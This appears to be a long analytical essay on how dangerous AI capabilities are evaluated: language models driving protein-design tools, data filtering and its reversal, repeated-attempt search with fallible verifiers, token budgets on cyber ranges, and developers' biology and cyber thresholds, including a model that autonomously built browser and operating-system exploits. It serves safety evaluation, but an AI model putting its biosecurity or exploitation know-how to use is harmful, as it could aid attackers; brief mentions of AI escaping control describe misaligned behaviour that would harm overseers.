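A protein-design tool is hard to use without training. The user has to find the right structure file, clean it up, choose software, run it with the right commands and interpret several confidence scores. A language model can do much of this from a plain-language request. A system that combines the two has the specialised tool's skill at design and the language model's breadth, so testing them separately could miss what they can do together.

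Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026) tested such combinations in *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*. They divided the redesign of a viral protein into one planning task and eight practical ones, and withheld the name of the virus and the property to be changed. Each language model could search the web and, where a task required it, use the tools biologists would use. Each model attempted every task ten times, and a program scored the practical tasks from 0 to 1. Eleven specialists did three of the tasks without AI, with time limits of one to four hours.

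| Average score | Specialists | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the whole project | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Generate variants with a design tool | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Choose the best variants | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

Specialists who had used such tools before averaged 0.94 at generating variants, while those with only the minimum qualifications averaged 0.72. Familiarity with the software therefore seems to matter even among people with a doctorate or similar experience, and a language model can supply that familiarity.

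The language models were much less reliable across the whole project. Gemini 3 Pro was the only one to get a perfect score at least once on each of the eight practical tasks. Its success rates were 100% on four of them and 30%, 30%, 50% and 60% on the rest, which multiply to 2.7%, or about one complete success in 37 attempts. This estimate is rough, partly because with only ten runs, a measured rate of 30% could reflect a true rate of 15% or 50%. The test also supplied correct answers from earlier steps where a task needed them, so mistakes did not carry over as they would in a real project. However, a real user could repeat a failed step if they could tell it had failed.

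Gemini did worst at two steps, identifying the parts of the protein that must not change and deciding on a design strategy. Both require a good understanding of the biology. Cai and colleagues did not give these tasks to the specialists, so there is no human comparison for the steps where the language models were weakest.

The scores may also be too low. Seven of the fifteen language models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, refused every task, so ABLE measured their refusals rather than their ability. Two open-weight models, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.2, often stopped before doing any work. They averaged 0.48 and 0.29 at generating variants, but 0.96 and 0.97 excluding runs that stopped early. A user might get past the early stops just by telling the model to continue.

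In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) found that every language-model agent they tested beat the median expert on three computer-based biology tasks, though the agents did worse where a task called for new reasoning. Chan and colleagues add that Claude has since designed protein binders (proteins that attach to a chosen target) on its own, and that laboratory tests confirmed the designs.

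Cai and colleagues conclude that language models can substantially lower the barriers to protein design. That is plausible, but they did not measure uplift directly, and they recommend that future studies do so. In one trial that Chan and colleagues cite, novices were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks with a language model as with the internet alone. ABLE also supplied preinstalled software and did not test whether the designed proteins would work, so it leaves out the difficulties of installing the software and producing a working protein.

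### Can developers remove a dangerous skill?

A general-purpose model may be harmless because it is weak at everything, like a small chatbot on a phone. A model that is strong at everything except the dangerous skills would be more useful. Developers could try to make one by filtering the training data so that the model never learns what an attacker would need. This works only if the dangerous skill is separable, meaning that removing it does little damage to the others.

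Hayes and colleagues tried this on ESM3-open, a specialised model. They removed 10.6 million protein sequences that closely matched those of viruses or of organisms and toxins on an official US list of dangerous agents. That is about 0.4% of the number of natural proteins used to train the largest ESM3. They also deleted 14% of the function keywords, including those for viruses and toxins. To measure the effect, they compared ESM3-open with a model of the same size, trained with the same amount of compute on the unfiltered data.

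One test asked the models to predict how mutations affect a protein, and compared the predictions with laboratory measurements. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect ranking. Filtering lowered the average correlation from 0.28 to 0.17 on 28 sets of measurements from viral proteins, but only from 0.46 to 0.45 on 189 sets from other proteins. It thus removed about two-fifths of the model's performance on viral proteins and almost none of it on other proteins, which is good evidence that this particular skill is separable.

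Filtering had much less effect on the ability to predict the shape of viral proteins, where the average score, also out of 1, fell only from 0.66 to 0.63. This is probably because proteins fold by much the same rules in viruses as in everything else, so the model could learn those rules from the remaining data. Even where filtering worked, the protection is limited, because EVMutation, an older statistical method that uses no deep learning, predicts the effects of viral mutations better than ESM3-open does. Someone who wanted those predictions could use EVMutation instead.

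Filtering is also partly reversible if developers publish the model. Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses known to infect humans out of its training data. Chan and colleagues describe a later study in which researchers trained the published model further on data from 110 such viruses, and it gained a modest ability to recognise immune-evading variants of one virus. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can block such retraining. If the model can be downloaded, the only obstacle is the work of collecting the missing data and training on it.

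Marshall and colleagues think that filtering could also work for general language models. They argue that only a tiny fraction of biological knowledge, such as protocols for obtaining the most dangerous pathogens, could contribute to a catastrophe. Developers could leave this material out of the training data, offer a wider band of sensitive material only to verified researchers, and let the model answer everything else. Their benchmark has 249 questions on the most dangerous topics, 149 on the wider band and 144 that a model should always answer. It measures whether a model refuses, so a perfect score would not show that the knowledge has been removed. The "tiny fraction" is the judgement of experts who drew up the list of topics, not a measurement.

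Unlike ESM3, a language model can also make up for a gap in its training by reading a document that the user supplies or that it finds on the web, or by operating a specialised tool that does what it cannot. Several of the ABLE tasks mainly require searching, handling files and choosing software, and a developer could hardly remove those abilities without ruining the model for ordinary work. To find out whether filtering has made a language model safe, evaluators therefore need to test it with the documents and tools that an attacker could give it.

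Dangerous and harmless skills are probably harder to separate in cybersecurity than in biology. Hayes and colleagues could recognise a dangerous protein sequence by its similarity to known ones, but there is no comparable way to pick out the code that teaches a model to attack computers. A programmer who repairs a security flaw has to notice it, understand what would trigger it and check that the repair works. An attacker needs nearly all of the same knowledge, and bug reports, security patches and textbooks on operating systems teach it to both. A developer could delete malicious programs and guides to using them from the training data, but a model that is good at finding and fixing bugs might work out much of the deleted material.

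Developers could use the comparison that Hayes and colleagues made to test whether exploiting and repairing software flaws are separable skills. They would train two otherwise identical models, one with filtered data, and measure how much each ability declines. If the filtered model became far worse at exploiting flaws but stayed about as good at repairing them, the skills would be separable. In practice, developers also restrict how people use the skill, which leaves the ability in the model. Marshall and colleagues note that OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as highly capable in cybersecurity and cited additional protections around automated research into software vulnerabilities.

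### Does danger require generality?

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, argues that the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and intelligence. ESM3 is highly skilled in biology, but it pursues no goals of its own and can do nothing outside that field. By this test it is a tool, and regulators should worry more about systems that can plan and act across many fields without supervision.

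Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that an expert who wants to build a biological weapon needs only a model that is good at biology, and that narrow skills could also be enough for damaging cyberattacks. It warns that people may dismiss these dangers if they doubt that we are close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do almost everything humans can. But it concedes that some risks, such as humans losing control of AI, do require AGI.

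That concession resolves much of the dispute. A system that escapes its developers' control must find computing power, avoid detection and cope with unexpected problems, which takes both breadth and autonomy. In misuse, the user can supply the goal and whatever abilities the model lacks. Aguirre's three properties are a reasonable guide to the danger of escape, but a regulator who relied on them alone would overlook misuse.

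Some of the examples in *Transformer* are weaker than its main argument. It suggests that GPT-4o's flattery may have contributed to several suicides, but GPT-4o is a general-purpose model. It also predicts that the first society-wide harms will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues likewise call the abilities of today's leading systems "jagged", since they can answer expert-level science questions but may fail to count the objects in a picture. But an uneven general-purpose model is not a specialised one. It can take instructions from a novice, explain its answers and run other software, whereas ESM3 needs a user who already knows what to ask for.

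The narrow-expertise argument is strongest when the attacker is an expert. A novice would need help with almost everything around the specialised tool, most likely from a language model. If the language model also runs the tool by itself for hours, the combined system starts to have all three of Aguirre's properties, even though the specialised tool has only one.

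## How does adding search change what is being evaluated?

A language model that runs a protein-design tool can do things that neither can do alone. Search can have a similar effect even in a system with only one language model. A system that makes a hundred attempts at a problem, or keeps improving its best attempt, can solve problems that its model nearly always fails in a single try. Evaluators who test only single attempts may underestimate what a user of the system could achieve.

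### Four ways to search for a solution

Repeated sampling is the simplest design. The system gives a language model the same problem many times, without showing it its other attempts, and with some randomness so that the answers differ. A verifier checks the answers, and the system submits one that passes. For a programming task, the verifier might run each candidate program against unit tests, which check that it gives the right output for particular inputs.

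Tree search also explores partial solutions, such as the first few lines of a calculation. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, survey systems of this kind, many of which adapt a method from game-playing programs called Monte Carlo tree search. The system repeats four steps:

1. It selects a promising partial solution.
2. It asks the language model for possible next steps.
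3. It estimates how good the results are, either by scoring the partial solution or by finishing it and checking the answer.
4. It uses that estimate to update the scores of the earlier steps that led there.

In the first step, the system has to balance lines that look good against lines it has barely tried. A common rule picks the option with the highest value of

average score + c√(ln N / n)

where n is the number of times the system has tried that option, N is the total for all the options at that point, and c sets how much it explores. Suppose c is 1, one option has averaged 0.6 over 50 tries, and the only other option has averaged 0.5 over two. Their values are about 0.88 and 1.91, so the system tries the second one next.

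Evolutionary search takes complete candidates and modifies the best ones. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, introduced in 2025, applies it to computer programs. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluator, which is code that runs any version and returns a score. AlphaEvolve then takes some earlier versions from a database, shows them to a Gemini language model with their scores and asks for changes. The evaluator scores the new version, and AlphaEvolve stores it for later rounds if it is promising. Google DeepMind has used the system on problems in mathematics, chip design and the scheduling of jobs in data centres.

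AlphaProof, also from Google DeepMind, searches for proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. Someone first has to translate the problem into Lean. A neural network then proposes a step, and Lean either rejects it or returns what remains to be proved. The search continues until nothing remains. Lean is extremely reliable at checking proofs, but it can't check whether the translation matches the original problem.

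AlphaProof learned by attempting millions of translated problems and training on the proofs it found. For very hard problems, it can also generate variants and train on those before returning to the original. Wei and colleagues explain that search alone guides a single answer without changing the model, whereas training on the results does change it. A test from before that training may no longer describe what the model can do.

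### What do repeated attempts add?

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 2% chance of answering a question correctly on each independent attempt, it has about an 18% chance of getting at least one correct answer in ten attempts and about an 87% chance in a hundred. Researchers call this chance "coverage". It is useful only if a verifier can pick out the correct answer, because someone who chooses one of the hundred answers at random is still right only 2% of the time.

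*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) compares coverage with standard ways of choosing an answer, such as taking the most common one. The gap can be large. Using data released with that paper, Iyengar (*Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, 2026) found that a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, reached 98% coverage on a set of mathematics problems, while choosing its most common answer was right only about 43% of the time.

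The formula can also mislead when problems differ in difficulty. Evaluators often know only a model's average success rate, and an average of 2% is compatible with very different results after a hundred attempts:

- If the model has a 2% chance on every problem, it solves about 87% of them.
- If it has a 4% chance on half the problems and no chance on the others, it solves about 49%.
- If it always solves two problems in a hundred and never solves the rest, it solves 2%.

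Repeated attempts are correlated, because a model that has failed a problem many times probably can't solve it. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved the average mathematics problem 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them at least once in ten attempts. Iyengar calculated 61% from the success rates on individual problems. This figure is lower because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Using a different model doesn't necessarily help much. Gemma-7B tended to fail on the same problems, with a correlation of 0.80 between the two models' success rates.

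Attempts that build on one another can succeed far more often than the formula predicts. Suppose a program needs three successive improvements, and each attempt at the next one has a 5% chance of working. A system that starts afresh every time must get all three at once, so its chance of success is about 0.0125% per attempt and 1.2% over a hundred attempts. If an evaluator recognises each improvement and the system keeps it, a hundred attempts are enough about 88% of the time. AlphaEvolve can benefit in this way because its evaluator returns a score, which can reward partial progress. A verifier that accepts only finished solutions would not identify which partial improvements to keep.

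### What happens when the verifier is wrong?

Real verifiers reject some correct answers and accept some wrong ones. Let τ be the probability that the verifier accepts a correct answer and f the probability that it accepts a wrong one. Iyengar defines a = τp as the probability that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and s = a + f(1 − p) as the probability that it is accepted at all. If the system chooses at random among the accepted answers, it submits a correct one with probability

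(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^k)

The second factor is the chance that the verifier accepts anything, which approaches 1 as the attempts increase. The first is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and more attempts do nothing to improve it. Here are the results for p = 2% and a verifier that accepts every correct answer:

| Wrong answers accepted | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | Unlimited attempts |
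|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 87% | 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 18% | 64% | 67% |
| 1 in 10 | 12% | 17% | 17% |

A verifier that wrongly accepts one answer in a hundred does little harm when a search system makes ten attempts, but causes serious problems when it makes a hundred. An evaluator who tests the system with only a few attempts could easily miss this.

False passes are also more common on hard problems. With the same 1% error rate, if a model solves a problem 20% of the time, its first pass comes after about five attempts on average and has a 96% chance of being correct. If it solves a problem only once in a thousand attempts, its first pass comes after about 90 attempts and has a 9% chance of being correct. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) gives this explanation for a rise in false passes on programming tasks, and concludes that a weak model with an unreliable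 verifier can't match the best models by trying more often. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern when people recheck accepted answers, and finds that language models used as judges underestimated how many of those answers were wrong.

Asking more judges may not fix this, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges, so a majority vote would also have accepted them.

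Evaluators testing for dangerous capabilities also need to ask whether an attacker would be able to tell which attempts worked. Evaluators usually know the right answer, so they can count a task as solved if any of fifty attempts succeeds. That is reasonable for many cyber tasks, since an attacker can often see whether an attack has given them access to a machine. It is much less reasonable for a toxin design that nobody can check without laboratory work. Even in cybersecurity, a failed attempt on a real network may alert the defenders and end the attack.

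### Why is document retrieval different?

A system that retrieves documents turns the question into search queries and adds text from the results to the model's prompt. A more elaborate system reads the results and searches again. Neither system needs a verifier, and an ordinary search engine ranks pages without checking whether their claims are true.

Retrieval can make answers worse. In *SAFESEARCH*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked a language model 1,000 health questions with and without web search. Its yes-or-no position changed in 46 cases, often towards accepting risky or unproven treatments. They then added one unreliable page to real search results in 300 test cases, using 17 models and three scaffolds. In the worst combination, GPT-4.1-mini with a scaffold that always searches once and then answers, the page led to the unsafe result 90.5% of the time. The risk depended on both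 the model and the scaffold, so a safety result for the model alone would not have been enough to assess it.

These tests measure how easily bad sources mislead a system, not whether good sources make it more capable. Both are hard to test repeatably on the open web because pages and rankings change. Using a fixed collection of documents makes a test repeatable, but the collection might leave out a page that an attacker would find.

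### Does a narrow verifier keep a system specialised?

A general language model is still general after someone attaches a proof checker to it, though one could argue that a search system is specialised if its verifier covers only one domain. Lean, for example, can check a proof but not a business plan, so a system that depends on Lean is useful only for mathematics that someone can state formally.

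AlphaProof supports the first view, because its search and its model are both specialised. Its network produces proof steps in Lean and would not be a useful assistant for other tasks.

AlphaEvolve supports the reply because it combines Gemini, a general-purpose model, with an evaluator that the user writes. The same system can work on geometry or scheduling problems, as long as someone can write code that scores the results. It is still narrower than Gemini alone, which can also do tasks that nobody has a reliable program for scoring, such as writing a condolence letter, but it covers far more than one domain.

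Whether a system counts as specialised depends on what the user can change. If a company offered AlphaEvolve with a fixed evaluator for chip layouts and returned only layouts, its customers would have a specialised system. If customers could write their own evaluators, they would have a much broader one. A thief who copied the whole system would also have Gemini, and could use it without the search.

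A system with a narrow verifier can still be dangerous. For example, the verifier could check whether an attack on a test computer works, which would focus the search on finding working attacks. A model whose attacks succeed 2% of the time could become quite effective with this search, even if the resulting system did nothing else.

Extra reasoning of the kind Google's Deep Think adds does not make a model specialised, and product labels are little help in judging whether a model is specialised. *Gemini 3 Deep Think* calls Deep Think "our specialized reasoning mode", but the mode is meant for science, research and engineering, and it runs on a general-purpose model.

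### How much do the budget and the harness matter?

Evaluators usually limit the number of tokens a model can use on a task, counting the text it reads, its reasoning and its output. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied how this limit affects results on two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for AI agents to attack. One, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from scouting a company's network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. The other, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on industrial control systems.

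On the cyber range "The Last Ones", Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens and 16 with 100 million. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished the range with a token limit below 30 million. An evaluator who set the limit at 10 million would have seen every model fail, and might have concluded that none could carry out the attack.

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish "The Last Ones". AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it did so in 3 of 10 attempts, averaging 22 steps, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. It did not complete "Cooling Tower". AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10, while GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones"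 in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, Mythos Preview's rise from three completions of "The Last Ones" to six could be chance. Its result on "Cooling Tower" is better evidence that the newer version was stronger.

These ranges have no active defenders, and the agents face no penalty for setting off alarms. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, three independent attempts have a 66% chance of at least one success, but an attacker facing a well-defended company might not get a second attempt.

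AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens on its shorter cyber tasks so that it can compare results over time. It uses these tasks to estimate a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks the model completes 80% of the time. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. For the strongest models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. AISI also found that the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a human would need, so a low limit cuts off the longest tasks first.

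More computation does not help everywhere. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with unusually large computing budgets on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, allowing up to 999 answers per attempt. In one version, the models learned whether each answer was correct or, on a medical benchmark, its score; in the other, they learned only that the answer had been saved. Submitting repeatedly helped on every benchmark, but on the medical one the models stopped improving within the usual budget. Feedback helped most on a set of very hard academic questions and on one of the two software benchmarks.

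This feedback gives the model a perfect verifier. A hacker may have something close to that, but a student with an unsolved exam question does not, so the version without feedback better shows how well the models answer such questions in ordinary use. McFadyen and colleagues sensibly removed multiple-choice questions from the academic benchmark, since a model with 999 submissions could try every option.

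They also compared one long attempt with several shorter ones at the same total cost. The shorter attempts helped most on question-and-answer tests and least on tasks where the model works in a persistent environment, such as a computer terminal. An agent that starts over has to rediscover what it had already learned about that environment.

The harness can matter as much as the budget. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that humans can solve but that were extremely difficult for AI systems when it came out in March 2026. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for the same model on the same day. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's features for managing the information a model keeps in its context. The Next Web's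 *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026) stresses that the difference is not progress over time.

The foundation uses the 62.7% score to compare models, because the Standard harness does not favour any company. But the 99.9% score is the relevant one for judging what Astra can achieve on these puzzles with good software around it, because someone trying to get the most out of a model would choose the harness that works best.

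### How did Google test Deep Think?

Deep Think is a good example of search built into a commercial product because it explores several hypotheses in parallel before it answers. According to the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), Google DeepMind ran a full set of safety tests because the system differed so much from earlier versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main suite of cyber tasks, Deep Think solved 73 of 76 easy tasks, all 13 medium ones and 3 of 13 hard ones.

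A task counted as solved if at least one attempt succeeded, with 10 attempts at each easy or hard task and 20 at each medium one. In a second cyber suite, Deep Think and the Gemini 2.5 Pro models had 50 attempts at each hard task, while other earlier models had between 10 and 30. At a 2% success rate per attempt, a model has an 18% chance of solving a task in 10 attempts and a 64% chance in 50. Some of Deep Think's apparent advantage over those earlier models could therefore come from the extra attempts.

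The same model card also shows how hard it is to define an attempt. Google DeepMind reported Deep Think's score on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad from single attempts, while the published scores it used for other companies' models were the best of 32. One attempt by Deep Think already contains several lines of reasoning, so this comparison may not put it at a disadvantage. A fair comparison would need to match the total computation.

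Google DeepMind also ran the safety tests on a preliminary version, which had a slightly different prompt and different settings for long answers from the released product, though it did not expect these differences to affect its conclusions. The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* describes a much slower version that took hours over its problems and won a gold medal at the Olympiad. That version went only to selected mathematicians and researchers, while the public version reached bronze level. Safety results for a system close to the public version are weak evidence about one that thinks for hours.

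Google's reporting was less complete when it upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) covers reasoning, science and programming but contains no safety results. It describes attempts more carefully, counting single attempts unless it specifies otherwise, and mentions blocking websites that might contain test answers. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, recounts in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that critics asked where the safety report was. Google replied that the upgrade did not trigger its formal requirements, but it had run additional tests and would share them.

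Later that month, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reported a full safety evaluation focused on Deep Think mode. In the cybersecurity tests, the model did considerably worse with Deep Think than without it once Google DeepMind accounted for the mode's cost, and the results did not suggest higher ability even with a lot of computation. This fits McFadyen and colleagues' finding that parallel work helps least in persistent environments, though the card gives no scores for the comparison and doesn't explain the result.

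Testing both modes was right because it showed that the mode using more compute was not more dangerous in this domain. The evidence is less clear for AI research. In Deep Think mode, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27 on a set of research-engineering tasks, compared with 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind does not specify in the card whether the older model also used Deep Think, so the improvement could come from the new model, the mode or both.

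### What does an evaluation have to specify?

Evaluators can classify a model or a whole system, and the better choice depends on what people will be able to change. If anyone can download a model, attackers can add their own tools and search, so evaluators have to build and test the strongest system those attackers could plausibly make, not just test the developer's own chatbot. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, evaluators can test the products it offers, plus whatever customers could build through its programming interface. Evaluators also need to test each of a model's modes. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), for example, describes a model with two modes and multi-agent abilities, meaning several copies can work together.

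Google DeepMind takes a mixed approach to cyber risk. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, the question is how far the model could reduce the cost of serious attacks "if integrated into an AI system". The model gets the classification, but the evidence has to come from systems that contain it. An evaluator who does this needs to record at least five things:

| Part | What to record |
|---|---|
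| Model | The exact version, and any training on the results of earlier searches |
| Tools | The harness, its memory features, and any web access, with the date and blocked sites |
| Verifier | What checks the answers, how often it is wrong, and whether a real user would have it |
| Attempts | How many, whether they share information, and whether any success counts or only the submitted answer |
| Budget | The limit per attempt and in total, and whether results were still improving at the limit |

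Evaluators also have to decide how to divide the budget between generating answers and checking them. Iyengar tested several fixed rules, such as always using the strongest model, and each fell at least 2.5 percentage points short of the best possible division in some setting. Choosing the division from a small trial with known answers came within 0.8 points of the best. A trial like this would be a small precaution before a resource-intensive safety test, at least where evaluators have enough similar tasks with known answers.

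It is harder to know when the total budget is large enough. AISI is trying to define a minimum informative budget by checking whether extra computation still lets a model solve harder tasks. On "The Last Ones", the first version of Mythos Preview was still making progress at 100 million tokens, so its three completions in ten attempts are a lower bound on what it could do there.

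## How does a test result become a danger classification?

Before a developer can use a model's score on a cyber range to choose safeguards, someone has to decide which harm to worry about, how much ability would make it likely, whether the test measures that ability and how much evidence is enough. OpenAI published most of these decisions for the biology tests of GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026.

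### From a threat model to safeguards

OpenAI's basic threat model in biology is a novice who wants to produce a known pathogen. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI hypothesises that laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for this novice. This skill includes troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing the work and rarely write down.

The Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for tying safeguards to capability levels, classifies a model as "High" in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help with a known threat. OpenAI's proxies for this ability include four sets of questions about laboratory work, each with an indicative threshold. For three sets, the threshold is roughly the score that only the best fifth of experts reach. For the fourth, it is the score that the experts' most common answers would get.

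OpenAI tried different prompts and scaffolds to elicit Astra's capabilities. Astra still refused many questions, because OpenAI trains its models to refuse some requests that could be misused. OpenAI therefore also calculated an upper bound on Astra's score by counting every refusal as a correct answer.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Score | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
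| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four thresholds when measured by the upper bounds. OpenAI doesn't give a rule for how many a model has to pass. Its staff concluded from the results that they should "precautionarily" treat Astra as High, adding that laboratory studies with real people might change that conclusion. It takes judgement to infer, from a model answering questions better than most experts, that it could help a novice do laboratory work.

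The classification then determines the safeguards. OpenAI reasons that a novice would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so a single dangerous answer matters less than continued access to that help. It relies on refusals, blocked outputs and account bans to make such access difficult.

OpenAI also used four prediction tasks based on laboratory data to check whether Astra reached the next level, "Critical", which concerns experts designing new threats. In one, the model had to predict how well variants of a virus shell used in gene therapy would assemble. Astra's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.528 with the measurements, below the indicative threshold of 0.600. A simple method using the protein model ESM-2 reached 0.288. Astra missed the other three thresholds by more, and OpenAI concluded that it was not Critical in biology.

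That conclusion follows from the numbers, but people chose the thresholds. OpenAI calls the 0.600 threshold preliminary and says setting the other three was difficult. It based those three partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. If the experts had preferred 0.50 for the virus-shell task, Astra would have passed one of the four thresholds, and OpenAI would have had to decide whether one was enough.

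### What the levels mean

Anthropic and Google have similar schemes. Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* has "Critical Capability Levels" and a new, lower tier of "Tracked Capability Levels".

| Developer | Lower level | Higher level |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: "meaningful assistance to 'novice' actors to create known severe threats" | Critical: "uplift an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector" |
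| Anthropic | CB-1: "the synthesis of non-novel weapons" | CB-2: "novel weapon synthesis" |
| Google | Tracked: "significant but not severe harm" | Critical: "additional expected harm at severe scale" |

OpenAI and Anthropic divide their levels mainly by whether the weapon is new, while Google divides its levels by the amount of harm. Both of Google's levels concern attackers with low to medium resources. A model that Google would call critical in biology may therefore be only High at OpenAI, so comparing the labels requires reading the definitions.

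The cyber definitions differ even more. Google's critical level is "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks", which describes help to a human attacker. OpenAI's Critical level describes what the model can do alone. A model reaches it in either of two ways:

- by finding unknown flaws and developing working exploits for them "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or
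- by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, "given only a high level desired goal".

Google also sets alert thresholds below its critical levels to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google examines how close it is to the critical level and prepares a response, which usually means adding safeguards. But if Google judges that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, it may move the alert threshold instead.

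In 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a scheme that sorts models into coloured zones according to the response they require. A model in the green zone can go into routine use with monitoring. Crossing the "yellow line", an early warning, calls for stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. Crossing the "red line" means suspending development or deployment. Evaluators still need a threat model and tests to decide where to set each line.

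### Reached, ruled out or neither

Evidence often shows neither that a model has reached a threshold nor that it falls short. For example, Astra's tacit-knowledge score of 63.3% doesn't show that it would reach 80%, but because the upper bound was 90%, OpenAI couldn't rule that out.

The details make a pass likely. The test has 60 questions, so the two percentages correspond to 38 and 54 correct answers. Astra refused or only partly answered about 16 questions and got 38 of the other 44 right, or 86%. If it did equally well on the questions it refused, its score with no refusals would also be about 86%. But those questions may be harder than the rest, and the published scores don't show whether they are.

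One convincing demonstration, such as a working attack on a real target, can show that a model has reached a threshold. Showing that a model is below the threshold is harder, because the developer has to argue from failed tests that nobody could get the model to reach it, even with better tools and more effort than the evaluators used. As models improve, there are more of them for which developers can't show either.

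Developers have often treated a model in this gap as if it had reached the threshold. Anthropic applied its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out the kind of help with weapons that the level guards against. Its *System card* (2025) for the model did not claim that the model gave such dangerous help. Google has written the same idea into one of its definitions, under which a model reaches the tracked level for stealth and awareness of its situation if its abilities mean that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

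### GPT-6 Astra: from "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI went through both stages with Astra's cyber abilities in less than a month. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level, citing a few days of internal tests and expert opinion. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stressed that this was a preliminary assessment and not yet a classification. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said that the company now believed Astra met it.

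OpenAI changed its verdict between August and September because it gathered more evidence, some of it much stronger than the rest. The definition of Critical was the same in both months.

Astra's most impressive result, 100% on ExploitBench, is also the weakest part of the evidence. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, and tests how far it can exploit them. Astra earned full marks for a flaw if any of five attempts took complete control of the program. OpenAI suspects contamination because information about these flaws was public before it trained Astra. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and used that. The threshold also requires a model to find flaws that nobody knows about, which ExploitBench doesn't test.

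OpenAI dealt with the contamination by compiling a second set of 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model. It also found and used two zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers, although this wasn't part of the task.

The most direct evidence came from tests that OpenAI's security experts supervised. They gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating system, ordinary debugging tools, web access and up to 64 copies of itself. They were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer it away from dead ends. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser, but the experts found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the normal protections. They asked it to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours.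 Astra also broke into the operating system's most privileged level within 12 hours.

Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, reached a more cautious conclusion. According to its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra found zero-days in a database system, a browser engine and a mobile phone. But it solved none of the seven "Elite" challenges, the hardest in the set, and did not successfully attack any fully hardened target. Irregular had also switched off the browser's sandbox, a layer of protection that a real attacker would also have to break through.

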